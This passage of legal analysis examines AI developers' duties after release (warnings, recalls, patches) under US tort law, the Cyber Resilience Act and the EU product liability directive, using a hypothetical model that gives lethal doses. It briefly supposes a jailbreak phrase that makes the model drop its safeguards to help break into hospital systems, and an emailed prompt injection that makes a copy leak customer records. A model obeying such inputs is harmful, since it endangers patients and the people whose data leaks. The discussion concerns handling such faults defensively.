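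An injured person must also prove that a warning would have prevented the injury. Wil-Rich argued that Lovick had not done so. Suppose M's developer had warned nobody. If Ana used a health app whose maker the developer knew, she could argue that a warning on 1 October 2027 would have given the maker about eight months to block dosing answers before her overdose. Ben could argue that the firm behind his derivative would have tested for the fault if it had seen a notice. Carla would have a much weaker case if her copy passed through several unknown people over ten years, because she would have to show that at least one of them would have seen the warning and acted on it.

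If the recipient ignored the developer's warning, the recipient's own fault matters. Schwenzer notes that under German law a person who keeps using a product after a warning may lose some or all of their compensation. A warning therefore protects the developer as well as the user, which gives the developer a reason to warn promptly.

### What the warning should contain

A warning that M "may produce inaccurate medical information" would be nearly useless because developers commonly attach such statements to every model. A reasonable notice about M would name the affected files, state that M recommends dangerous doses, list the drugs involved if the developer knows them, and tell people to stop using M for dosing until they have installed the corrected version. It should also give an address for reporting injuries.

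The notice should also help people recognise the model. A developer can publish a digital fingerprint of the original file, a short code that anyone can calculate from their own copy to check for a match. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint, so it will not identify compressed or retrained versions. For those, the developer could publish a few test questions with the wrong answers that M typically gives. A derivative's maker could run the questions in minutes. Correct answers would not prove the derivative safe, but wrong ones would be a good reason to withdraw it.

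The developer should also write directly to the deployers and hosting sites it knows about. Patients who use a symptom checker may never have heard of M and could not act on a notice about model weights.

#### Warnings that help attackers

Publishing details of a dosing error is unlikely to hurt anyone, but criminals could exploit some other faults if the details were published. Suppose a short phrase made M ignore its safeguards and give detailed help with breaking into hospital computers. A public notice that included the phrase would reveal it to criminals who have copies of M.

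The developer of a hosted model can fix a fault before disclosing it. This works much less well for released weights, because the faulty copies remain usable after the corrected version comes out. A developer that waits for everyone to replace the file will never disclose the fault.

The developer's best course is usually to publish a notice that names the affected files and recommends the new version, without explaining how to exploit the old one. It can give the technical details privately to firms and hosting sites that need them to protect others. However, firms the developer has never heard of will not get those details, and criminals can learn even from the short notice that the old version is worth keeping.

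Both American rules can take account of the danger that a warning itself creates. Section 10 weighs the risk against the burden of warning, and a court could count the new danger as part of that burden. The continuing-risk rule requires only reasonable care, so in a few cases a developer might reasonably keep a fault secret, like the stranded driver who stays put. Courts should be sceptical of this argument when the fault endangers the model's users, as M's doses do, because users need to know about the fault in order to stop using the model.

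### The incentive not to look

If a developer must warn only about dangers it knows of, it may prefer not to test for them. A test showing that its model gives lethal dosing advice would create a duty to warn, and a plaintiff could use the test report as evidence.

Ramakrishnan regards this as a general weakness of tort law for advanced AI. The prospect of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, although society depends heavily on them to discover those risks. He concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse, and that government bodies or credible independent experts need the power to check that developers are investigating properly.

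Ignorance is not a complete defence. Section 10 covers dangers that a seller "reasonably should know" about, and section 321 of the first Restatement covered dangers that a person should have realized. A developer that receives 50 complaints about drug doses and reads none of them should know that M is dangerous. A jury could also find that a developer should have known this if it gave M a medical purpose and never tested its medical answers.

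Competitors' conduct can help show what a developer should have known. In *Lovick*, the jury heard about Deere's search for its customers and its warnings to them, and the Iowa Supreme Court thought even Deere's offer of a new safety latch was relevant to the nature of the danger. If three rival developers had tested their models for dosing errors and found them, M's developer would struggle to explain why it had not tested. The comparison loses its force if nobody in the industry tests.

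The reply is still incomplete because it is harder to prove that a developer should have known of a fault than to produce an internal email describing it. The plaintiff has to show, sometimes years later, what a reasonable investigation would have found. Wil-Rich investigated accidents as it learned of them, and the jury heard evidence of nine. A manufacturer that had kept no record of complaints might have faced a weaker case.

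German law deals with the problem more directly because failing to monitor is itself a breach. Pinsent Masons describes a duty to monitor products and react appropriately to defects, and a manufacturer that fails to do so is likely to be negligent. An injured person must still show that proper monitoring would have revealed the danger in time. The 1981 rulings do not specify how much testing is enough, and a developer could argue that reading complaints and research papers satisfies them.

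Releasing weights affects this incentive in two opposing ways. The developer gets no logs from the released copies, so it loses its most useful source of information about faults. If it also runs M as a hosted service, it can learn from the service's logs, and a fault that appears there is probably in the released copies too. But anyone who has the weights can test them, including university researchers, competitors and safety organisations, and can report faults that the developer would rather not find. A developer that receives such a report can no longer claim ignorance, even if it chose not to test for the fault itself.

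A company that publishes weights but gives no contact address, or deletes messages unread, should therefore be in no better position than one that reads the reports it receives. Under a "should know" standard, courts can treat it that way without new legislation. They would have more difficulty with a fault that no outsider has looked for. Independent testing of the kind Ramakrishnan proposes would help most with such faults.

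## What recall law requires

In a recall, the maker takes a product back, repairs it or disables it, whereas a warning only informs people of the danger. M's developer could not have recalled copies on strangers' computers, and an American court would probably not have expected it to try. American judges have mostly left recalls to regulators, whose rules are designed for makers that can find and fix their products.

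### Why American courts leave recalls to regulators

Under section 11 of the Restatement on product liability, a commercial seller or distributor can be liable for failing to recall a product only if the government has specifically ordered the recall under a statute or regulation, or the company has chosen to undertake one. Even then, the company is liable only if it handles the recall less carefully than a reasonable company would and someone is harmed as a result. Bexis (2024), who blogs as an advocate for drug and device makers, calls the claim that a company should have recalled a product sooner "garbage." A leading court decision supports his view.

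In May 1986, Michael Gregory, a sheet metal worker, was injured while operating a press brake, a machine that bends metal. Cincinnati Incorporated had built it in 1964. The trial judge instructed the jury on a continuing duty to repair or recall the machine. In *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc* (1995), a majority of the Michigan Supreme Court held that no such duty existed and that the instruction was an error requiring reversal.

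The majority in *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc* reasoned that a jury in a design case has to weigh the product's risks and usefulness as they stood when the manufacturer made it, and that evidence about later conduct distracts from that decision and could taint the verdict. The majority also thought that agencies or the legislature could better decide when a manufacturer should have to repair or recall a product.

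The same court had recognised a post-sale duty to warn 36 years earlier, in *Comstock*. But a warning costs much less than rebuilding 22-year-old machines in other companies' factories. The drafters of the Restatement also worried that making products safer would become very expensive if every safer design obliged a manufacturer to recall the older ones. AI developers could make this argument forcefully, because they release new models every few months and each is usually safer than the last in some respect.

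A separate opinion in *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc* was more open to a duty beyond warning. It agreed that Gregory could not rely on such a duty, because people had recognised the danger of press brakes for decades before 1964. It suggested that in other cases a manufacturer's duty after the sale might range from sending a letter to supplying a corrective device. M's fault fits that reasoning better than the press brake does, provided that the developer could not have found the fault before release. The corrected version of 1 October 2027 is a kind of corrective device.

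Leaving recalls to agencies works only if an agency has the power to order them. American consumer product law does not cover factory machinery, so the consumer regulator could not have ordered a recall of the press brake in *Gregory*. American regulators likewise have few clear powers to recall an AI model, so a court that followed *Gregory* might be leaving the decision to agencies that cannot order a recall.

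### Voluntary recalls that go wrong

A company that promises a recall can leave people worse off than if it had promised nothing. Regulators may stop pressing it, and others who know about the danger may assume the company is dealing with it. Section 11 therefore requires a company that voluntarily undertakes a recall to use reasonable care. *Post-Sale Duties*, published by the insurer Medmarc, adds that a manufacturer can be liable for carelessness after the sale even if the product was sound when sold. A later warning does not excuse the sale of a defective product.

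Suppose M's developer announces on 1 October 2027 that it is "recalling" M and will ask every hosting site to remove it, but then writes only to Hugging Face. In December a health app's maker downloads M from another site, and in June 2028 Ana takes the dose the app recommends. She could argue that the developer undertook a recall and performed it carelessly, but she would still have to prove that the other site would have removed the file if asked. Her claim under section 11 would also depend on a court treating the free release as commercial distribution.

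If the developer had promised nothing, she would have no claim under section 11, which gives cautious companies a reason to do less. But a developer can easily comply with the rule by describing its action accurately. It can announce a withdrawal rather than a recall, stating that it has stopped supplying M and published a corrected version, but cannot retrieve copies already downloaded.

### A car recall from defect report to repair

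The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs the most developed American recall system, which covers vehicles. A manufacturer that decides one of its vehicles has a safety defect must report the defect, the number of vehicles affected and the planned remedy to NHTSA. According to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), the agency influenced 102 of that year's 891 vehicle recalls, but those 102 covered just over half of the 29.3 million vehicles recalled.

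The manufacturer must then send a first-class letter to every registered owner within 60 days. It usually buys the addresses from companies that collect state registration records. If it has no remedy yet, it must send an interim letter and write again when it has one. Between 2021 and 2025, 79% of recalls had a final remedy within about two months. In 41 recalls, covering some 6 million vehicles, owners waited more than a year for one.

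The owner takes the car to a dealer, who repairs it free of charge. Dealers cannot sell new vehicles that still need the repair, although they can usually sell used ones. The manufacturer reports every quarter on how many vehicles it has repaired. NHTSA can order further notices but cannot force owners to have the work done, according to its report to Congress, *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026). NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* notes that vehicle recalls do not expire, so an owner who ignores the first letter can still respond years later.

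Even with a register of owners, many recall letters don't lead to repairs. NHTSA's report to Congress draws heavily on the recall of Takata airbags, the largest in American history. In older recalls, up to 30% of unrepaired vehicles change owner or address each year. In one trial, door-to-door canvassers found that nearly half of the registration details were wrong. About 40% of owners surveyed blamed inconvenience for not getting the repair. Some who had received letters thought the airbag might fail to inflate, when it could explode and fire metal fragments into the car.

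Some governments give owners a stronger reason to get recalled vehicles repaired. Germany can withdraw a vehicle's registration if the owner ignores a recall. Australia temporarily refused to register vehicles with unrepaired Takata airbags, and NHTSA credits it with a completion rate of 99.9%. NHTSA is wary of copying this, because older cars tend to belong to poorer households that may have no other transport.

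### Consumer goods, medical devices and the European Union

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) handles most American recalls of household goods. A recalling company agrees to a corrective action plan, which covers publicity, the remedy and the destruction of returned goods. Recalls rely heavily on publicity because few shops record who bought a toaster. The company then sends the CPSC monthly progress reports. For recalls closed between February 2016 and May 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that only 61% of firms had filed more than three-quarters of these reports.

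In the United States, a medical device recall often leaves the device where it is. The manufacturer may repair it, relabel it or update its software, and must tell the Food and Drug Administration if it does so to reduce a risk to health. For some implants and life-supporting devices, the agency can also require manufacturers to track each device to the patient, which makes owners easier to find than those of ordinary household appliances.

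The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024 to consumer products not covered by equivalent rules, distinguishes recall from withdrawal. A business that recalls a product must directly notify every affected consumer it can identify, and publish a notice to reach the others. The notice must not play down the risk with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary". Consumers can generally choose between at least two of three remedies: repair, replacement and refund.

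The regulation covers products supplied free in the course of business, which supports applying it to M. But it defines a product as an "item", and it is debatable whether a downloadable file counts as one. If it does, a replacement file would be the only remedy of much use, since people who got M for free have no payment to be refunded.

### How much a recall leaves in use

Recall statistics differ in what they count. The most recent general figure for American consumer goods comes from CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018). The campaign group Kids In Danger gives a newer figure for children's products in *New KID Reports Show Urgent Improvements Needed* (2024).

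| Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 73.4% | The average for vehicle recalls begun in 2024 that had at least five quarterly reports or had already reached 100% |
| 65.8% | A weighted average for vehicle recalls begun from 2012 to 2022, counting the share of vehicles repaired |
| 65% | Consumer goods corrected in 865 cases from the fiscal years 2014 to 2016, including goods that manufacturers and shops still held |
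| 22% | Children's products recalled in 2022 that consumers already had |

The 73.4% figure may be slightly high because it includes recalls that finished quickly but leaves out slower ones that did not yet have five reports. The average for 2023 recalls was 67.0%. Completion also depends heavily on vehicle age, and owners of vehicles up to three years old complete about 87% of repairs.

The 65% rate for consumer goods is about ten years old, and it is a poor guide to what happens in people's homes because it includes stock in companies' own warehouses, which is easy to correct. The 22% rate is a better guide to what happens after a sale, but it comes from a small sample. Kids In Danger requested records on 96 recalls and received only 34 reports with enough data (*Recall Reality*, 2024).

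Roughly a quarter to a third of recalled vehicles stay unrepaired, even though cars are registered with the government and dealers fix the defects for free. For children's products in people's homes, which mostly lack such records, the share may be over three-quarters.

### Recalls by remote update

Manufacturers can now fix some faults remotely. Recalls that carmakers remedied at least partly by over-the-air update (software sent wirelessly to the vehicle) covered about 4.4 million vehicles in 2025. These updates remove the trip to the dealer, but the new software may not fix the fault.

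#### Tesla's Autopilot

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. NHTSA had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. Tesla disagreed with the agency's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024), but still sent out a software update. It enlarged some warnings, checked drivers' attention more strictly and suspended Autopilot for a week after repeated lapses.

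Four months later, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a "recall query", its term for an inquiry into whether a recall has worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes after the update and the agency's own tests. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, investigators counted 20 crashes in updated vehicles. When they covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

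The remedy also included an optional part, a simpler way to switch on Autopilot, meant to stop drivers from thinking the car was steering itself when it was not. Owners of recalled cars had to turn it on in a menu and could turn it off again while driving. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible.

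Twenty crashes among 2 million cars do not prove that the update failed. NHTSA asked Tesla for data that could show whether it did: when each car received and installed the update, how far cars drove each week with and without it, how many warnings drivers got, and how many owners had the optional setting on. It also asked why Tesla's recall excluded related safety updates, including one to reduce skidding on wet roads.

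#### Waymo's driverless taxis

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has more control over its cars than Tesla does because it owns them. In September 2025 it deployed software that changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

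Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected systems between 5 and 17 November. It decided to conduct a recall on 2 December and filed its report on 10 December. All the updates were installed before the recall officially began, and Waymo had no letters to send because the vehicles had no outside owners.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and most of the incidents under review had happened after the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. In one, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the road. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, is also examining two incidents in Austin from January 2026. Waymo says it has received no school-bus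 citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is some evidence of improvement, though police do not issue a citation for every violation.

Waymo can also limit what its cars do while it works on a fix. After finding that its cars might drive into floodwater, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps. Every affected vehicle had this interim update by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA. When cars risked entering closed construction zones on freeways, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had a remedy, according to a June 2026 letter from NHTSA. On 30 November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

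The developer of a hosted model can restrict its use, much as Waymo could keep its cars off the freeway. On 1 September 2027, M's developer could have blocked all questions about drug doses on its own service while it looked for a proper fix. It had no comparable way to restrict downloaded copies.

### What a recall needs

Recall law assumes that the maker can find the people who have the product, offer them a remedy and give them a reason to accept it. If they don't respond, it helps if someone can disable the product.

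| | Car | Connected device, such as a smart lock | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the owners | State registers, often out of date | Customer accounts, if owners set them up | Unnecessary, because the developer has the model | No register; at most, records from the developer's own page |
| Remedy | Free repair at a dealer, or an update | An update over the internet | One change on the developer's machines | A corrected file that each user must fetch and install |
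| Reason to respond | The owner's own safety; in some countries, loss of registration | Little effort, as many updates install themselves | No response needed | Often weak, since changing models means new testing and the danger may fall on others |
| Disabling it | Seldom possible remotely, but governments can keep it off the road | Often possible while it is online | The developer can switch it off | The developer cannot |

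A phone maker can update a phone it sold years ago because the phone still connects to the maker's servers, but a weights file has no such connection. The program that runs the file could check for warnings or new versions, but someone else usually writes that program, and the user can run it offline. Accepting the corrected file doesn't delete the old one, so every user can go back to the original M, much as Tesla owners could turn off the optional setting.

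### The parts that survive for weights

The ban on selling new cars with an open recall is easy to apply to model weights. M's developer can stop supplying the faulty file, and a regulator with the power to order this could check that it had done so. The free remedy is easier to provide for weights than for cars, because the developer makes one corrected file that everyone can copy, while a carmaker may need millions of airbags and thousands of mechanics.

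The developer can still give notice, but notice is less effective, much as it is for toasters. Something closer to a real recall is possible through the firms that run M in their own products, because each can replace M for all its users at once, as Waymo updated its cars. If ten such companies handled most of the dosing questions put to M, persuading those ten to replace it would remove most of the danger, even though thousands of copies remained on other computers. The developer cannot compel them, but a company that kept using M after a clear warning would have trouble defending against a negligence claim.

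Liability for a badly performed recall also remains, and it should cover the quality of the remedy. Waymo installed its fix on every car, but the violations continued. M's developer should therefore test the corrected version on the questions the original got wrong, and on similar ones, before telling people it is safe to switch. A regulator could run the same tests.

Nobody could calculate a completion rate for M. The developer may know that the file was downloaded 10,000 times from its page, but one person may account for 50 of those downloads, and another may have shared a single download with 50 colleagues. Many copies will sit unused on old disks. Downloads of the corrected version would show some interest in the remedy, but not whether those users had stopped using the original.

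## The duty to supply software updates

A patch is a change that a software maker publishes to correct a program people already have. A programmer rewrites and tests the few faulty lines, and each user's computer then replaces the old lines with the new ones. A computer that never fetches the patch keeps the fault. Tesla and Waymo could send their fixes straight to the cars, but people who hold copies of M have to fetch the corrected version themselves.

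### Correcting a model

If a released model recommends the wrong dose of a drug, the developer has to train it further on better answers and publish a new file. The developer can't just correct one line, because the same billions of numbers produce the model's medical advice and everything else it writes. The extra training may also change how the model summarises a contract or refuses a dangerous request, and testers will find only the changes they look for. A firm that has built a product on the old model therefore has good reason to test everything again before switching. It may also have to download hundreds of gigabytes, whereas an ordinary software patch is often small.

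Some faults in models are ordinary software faults. CMS, a law firm, describes about 100 models on a large public repository that ran malicious code as soon as someone loaded them. A developer can fix that fault by storing the same weights in a safer file format. It can also patch the program around the weights without changing them, for example by adding a filter that refuses questions about doses. Such a patch helps only people who run the developer's program.

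### How many people install a fix

Log4j is a free component that many Java programs use to keep logs. A flaw disclosed in December 2021 let attackers take over a computer by getting a certain line of text into a log. The volunteers who maintain Log4j published a fix almost at once. Two years later Veracode, a software security company, scanned about 38,000 applications containing Log4j and found vulnerable versions in 38% of them. Only 2.8% of the applications still had a version open to the 2021 attack. Most of the other vulnerable ones used a much older branch, with different flaws, that the volunteers had stopped supporting in 2015.

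Sonatype, which runs the main public repository of Java components, reports that about 13% of Log4j downloads in 2025 were of versions vulnerable to the 2021 attack, although safe versions had been available for free for nearly four years. Sonatype and Veracode measured different things. Sonatype counted downloads, and one automated system may download the same file thousands of times. Veracode's customers pay for security checks and are probably more careful than most.

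Log4j usually sits inside other programs, and many owners of those programs did not know they had it. A patient using a health app that runs M may not know that either. Weights can also stay in use for a long time. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and in 2025 it was still among the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Download counts do not show how many people have moved from a faulty version of a model to a corrected one.

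### Duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's main law on updates is the Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024). It places most of its duties on manufacturers, and these duties start on two different dates.

| Duty | Starts | Lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Handle security flaws | 11 December 2027 | For the support period, normally at least five years |
| Keep published security updates available | 11 December 2027 | Ten years from each update, or the rest of the support period if longer |
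| Report flaws that attackers are exploiting | 11 September 2026 | Even after support ends |

#### Handling flaws

The manufacturer sets the support period and must tell buyers when it ends. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product, and can be shorter than five years only if they will use it for less than that. An AI developer might declare two years because it replaces its models every few months, but the long use of BERT suggests that users may not replace theirs as quickly.

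A manufacturer does not have to patch every flaw. According to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), a smart home hub that attackers could take over remotely may need an immediate patch. If an attacker would have to open an office printer and solder something to its circuit board, the manufacturer may only need to document the flaw and advise users. Security updates must be free, and the manufacturer must issue them separately from new features where technically feasible. Separation will seldom be feasible for weights, since retraining can change other behaviour along with the flaw.

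Consumer products should normally install security updates automatically unless the user opts out. This requirement does not apply to components meant mainly for other products, and a developer could argue that weights are such components. The act does not hold a manufacturer responsible when users fail to install an update.

The manufacturer may stop fixing older versions if users can move to the latest one free of charge and without extra cost for hardware or software. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a March draft that the Commission finalised in July, counts compulsory purchases of new hardware as extra cost, but not staff time or routine testing. A developer therefore could not stop fixing an 8-billion-weight model that runs on a personal computer and instead point its users to a model that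 needs eleven high-end graphics chips.

#### Keeping updates available

Under Article 13 of the act, a fix that a manufacturer issues in October 2028 must stay available until at least October 2038. Manufacturers may also keep public archives of old versions if they give users a clear, easy-to-find warning about the risks of unsupported software. A developer could therefore keep an old model online for researchers, but this permission does not excuse the developer from liability to someone the model injures.

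#### Reporting exploited flaws

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must notify a national computer security team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). A final report is due within 14 days of a fix. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents. The maximum penalty for breaching the act is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to CMS.

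The reporting duty covers products already on the market (Jones Day, 2026), but it does not require a manufacturer to report attacks it knew about before 11 September 2026. The reporting period starts when an initial assessment makes the manufacturer reasonably certain that someone is exploiting the flaw. A developer of open weights will usually depend on outsiders to tell it about attacks.

The definition of an exploited flaw fits open models awkwardly because it requires reliable evidence that an attacker used the flaw in a system "without permission of the system owner". It covers a criminal who hides instructions in an email to make a company's copy of M leak customer records. But a criminal who strips the safeguards from a copy on his own computer is the system owner, so the developer probably has nothing to report.

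### When a model is a "product with digital elements"

The act applies to a "product with digital elements" if people can be expected to use it with a direct or indirect connection to a device or network. Taylor Wessing (2025) contrasts this with the AI Act, which covers models regardless of connectivity. In its FAQs, the Commission treats even an offline text editor as indirectly connected, through the operating system of the computer it runs on. The same reasoning would cover a model running on an ordinary laptop.

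Where the software runs matters more. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, explains that the final guidance covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems. It excludes software that they only access remotely, unless that software supports the functions of a covered product. A downloadable model is therefore more likely to be covered than a chatbot used in a web browser. If the developer also offers a phone app that depends on its hosted model, the act covers the hosted model as part of the app.

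A bare weights file is harder to classify. The act defines software as "computer code", which under the Commission's draft guidance generally means instructions that a processor executes or text in a programming language. Weights are neither, so a developer that publishes only weights could argue, as under the product liability directive, that it has supplied data rather than software. The argument is weaker if the release includes the code that runs the model, and weaker still if the developer packages both as an app. The Commission has left open whether it will issue guidance on how the act fits with the AI Act, and a court may have to decide how to classify weights first.

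Firms that use M can less easily dispute the duty to supply updates. A company is responsible for its whole product, including free components, and CMS applies this rule to AI models. According to the Commission's FAQs, if M's developer offers no help, the firm can disable the affected function, replace the component or write its own patch. It must share any patch it writes with whoever maintains the component. The act thus places the duty on the company that can change the copy its customers are using.

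#### M's dates

M and its corrected version both came out before the main duties begin. Those duties apply to an older product only if someone substantially modifies it on or after 11 December 2027. Later downloads of the same version would not trigger them, because under the Commission's draft guidance software supplied online enters the market once, when the manufacturer first offers it, and every copy of that version shares the date. M's developer would like to use this reasoning in the separate dispute about when the directive's ten-year expiry period starts. The comparison is weaker because the draft guidance, by its own terms, does not apply to other EU laws.

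A later update could bring M within the act if it is a substantial change, meaning one that affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. Under the Commission's draft, this depends on how the change affects risk, not on its size. Adding a "remember me" button to a login page can be substantial because it leaves data on the device that thieves could steal, while security fixes usually are not. Replacing all of M's weights to correct some doses would therefore not be enough by itself to count as a substantial change.

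CMS regards fine-tuning as a strong indicator of substantial modification. That seems too strict for a developer only repairing its own model, but it suits a firm that turns a general model into a medical adviser. The firm's duties cover only what it changed, unless the change affects the security of the whole product. Fine-tuning can alter weights throughout a model, so the firm would struggle to identify an unaffected part.

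Even if M had been released in 2028, the act would probably not have required its developer to correct the doses. A vulnerability is a flaw that a "cyber threat" can exploit, and M gives dangerous advice without anyone attacking it. This would be different if attackers could use a flaw in M to change the doses a clinic's software recommended.

### Control under the product liability directive

The European Union's 2024 product liability directive makes manufacturers liable for some of the harm that follows when they do not publish updates, but it does not require them to publish any. According to the Commission's FAQs, manufacturers are also liable for defects that an update introduces. A corrected M that gave safe doses but dangerous advice on allergies could therefore create new claims.

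Normally a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, a substantial modification or "a lack of software updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety", as long as the cause was within its control. Control also matters in two other ways:

- A court assessing whether a product is defective considers the moment it left the manufacturer's control, if that was later than its release.
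- A manufacturer can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Where the manufacturer keeps control, "the time" includes the whole period of control.

A manufacturer has control if it "has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", itself or through someone else. It also has control over changes and additions that it makes, authorises or consents to. An open licence permits anyone to modify M, but it would be a stretch to treat that general permission as consent to each derivative, many of which the developer has never heard of.

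#### Whether the developer of open weights keeps control

M's developer published a corrected version seven months after release, which is evidence that it could supply updates and so, on this view, kept control of M. The developer would answer that it supplied a new model and could not alter the copies of M on other people's disks, just as a toaster maker that launches a safer toaster does not control the ones it has already sold.

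The wording favours continued control, because the definition requires an ability to supply updates and does not mention an ability to install them. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing update where its supply or installation is beyond the manufacturer's control, for example because the owner did not install it. That exception would be unnecessary if the user's freedom to refuse an update already ended the manufacturer's control.

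The comparison with toasters is also weaker than it looks. Many ordinary updates replace whole files, and a user can often swap one version of M for another in the same program within minutes. A developer also could not end its control simply by deciding to publish no more versions, since control depends on the ability to supply them.

It is hard to tell when a developer's control would end. Nearly any software company can publish a new version for as long as it exists, so control could last until the expiry period cuts off the claim. A court might find that control had ended when the developer no longer had the staff, data or money to retrain the model, or when the new version differed too much to replace the old one. The second possibility would significantly limit how long control lasts for AI models, because a developer's next model is often a different size and needs different hardware.

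#### Ana under both readings

Suppose Ana is in Germany and sues under the directive over her June 2028 overdose. M gave the dangerous dose from the beginning, so she does not need to rely on a missing update. The developer is liable under both readings unless it proves that nobody could have discovered the fault in time. It found the fault itself six months after release, so it would struggle to show that the same tests were impossible in March 2027.

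The readings would produce different results if new research had first made the fault detectable in August 2027. If the developer still had control then, its defence would fail because the fault became discoverable while it had control. If control ended when each copy left the developer's page, the defence might succeed for a copy downloaded in June 2027 but not for one downloaded in September. The result for Ana would then depend on when her copy was downloaded, which she does not know.

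Or suppose that the dose in M's output was the accepted one in March 2027, but medical authorities halved the accepted dose in January 2028. M would then have become dangerous even though it had not changed.

| Facts in Ana's case | Developer kept control | Control ended when the copy left the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing could have found the fault at release | Liable | Liable |
| The fault became discoverable only in August 2027 | Liable | Depends on when someone downloaded the copy |
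| The dose became unsafe in January 2028, and the developer published no correction | Liable | Not liable under the directive |
| The dose became unsafe in January 2028, and the app's maker ignored a prompt correction | Probably not liable | Not liable under the directive |

Continued control is therefore less harsh on developers than it appears, because a developer that promptly publishes a correction has a good defence to a claim based on a missing update, even though old copies remain in use. In the third row, if a court found that control had ended, Ana would have to prove fault under national law, perhaps by arguing that the developer should have monitored medical guidance.

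The correction does not protect the developer if the fault was there from the start. Under the directive, a third party's act or omission does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so M's developer owes Ana no less if the maker of her health app carelessly ignored the October 2027 version. Ana's own carelessness could reduce her compensation if she ran M herself and ignored a clear notice. Publishing the correction is not treated as an admission, because a product is not defective merely because the manufacturer later issued a better version.

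A developer's breach of the Cyber Resilience Act can also help a claimant, because a court presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. For example, if a developer covered by the act left a serious security flaw unrepaired and attackers used it to alter a patient's dose, the patient could try to rely on that presumption.

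### Updates in American law

No federal statute requires the makers of ordinary software to keep patching it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, has acted against particular companies. In 2013 it accused the phone maker HTC of releasing software that let apps bypass users' permissions, and the settlement required HTC to develop and release patches. In 2016 the FTC accused ASUS, which makes internet routers, of leaving flaws open that hackers used to reach storage devices belonging to more than 12,900 customers. The routers' update checker had also often shown the software as current when a newer version existed. ASUS agreed to notify customers about future updates.

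The FTC could make similar demands of an AI developer, especially one that had promised to support its model. It could also pursue firms that ignore a fix. In January 2022 it warned companies to repair Log4j and reminded them of Equifax. That credit bureau had left a known flaw unpatched, exposed the data of about 147 million people and agreed to pay up to $700 million. A firm that kept M in a health app after learning about the doses could face a similar unfairness complaint. But the FTC has limited staff and chooses its cases, so most users of a faulty model could not count on its help.

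Customers often cannot tell how long a product will receive software updates. In 2024, FTC staff looked for this information on manufacturers' websites for 184 connected products and could not find it for nearly 89% of them. A model developer can easily avoid this problem by stating on the model card how long it will publish corrections.

Makers of medical devices have a firmer duty. In December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and may be vulnerable to attack. When applying to market such a device, the maker must give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after launch. The maker must also provide patches on a reasonable regular schedule, and sooner for critical flaws. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, which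 have their own regulations.

Like the European act, section 524B concerns security, so it would not directly require a correction to M's doses. But a firm that built M into a regulated dose calculator would need some way to replace or repair the model when security required it. Having the weights helps, because the firm can retrain M itself if the developer stops publishing corrections, while a firm using a hosted model has to wait for its supplier.

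## Orders to withdraw or recall a model

The European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a developer that fails to comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement of this kind began on 2 August 2026. California and New York, the American states with the best-known laws on advanced AI, have not given their regulators this power.

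### Definitions written for systems

The AI Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall, set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, apply to AI systems, such as a health app, and not to the models inside them. Withdrawal is any measure "aiming to prevent" the supply of a system that has not yet reached its users. Recall is any measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return to its provider (the Act's word for the developer), or to take it out of service or disable it.

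The Act uses the same two words for models without defining them again, so the Commission and the courts will probably borrow these definitions. They suit developers of open weights in one respect, because a measure counts as a recall based on its aim, so a developer could carry one out even if many copies stayed in use.

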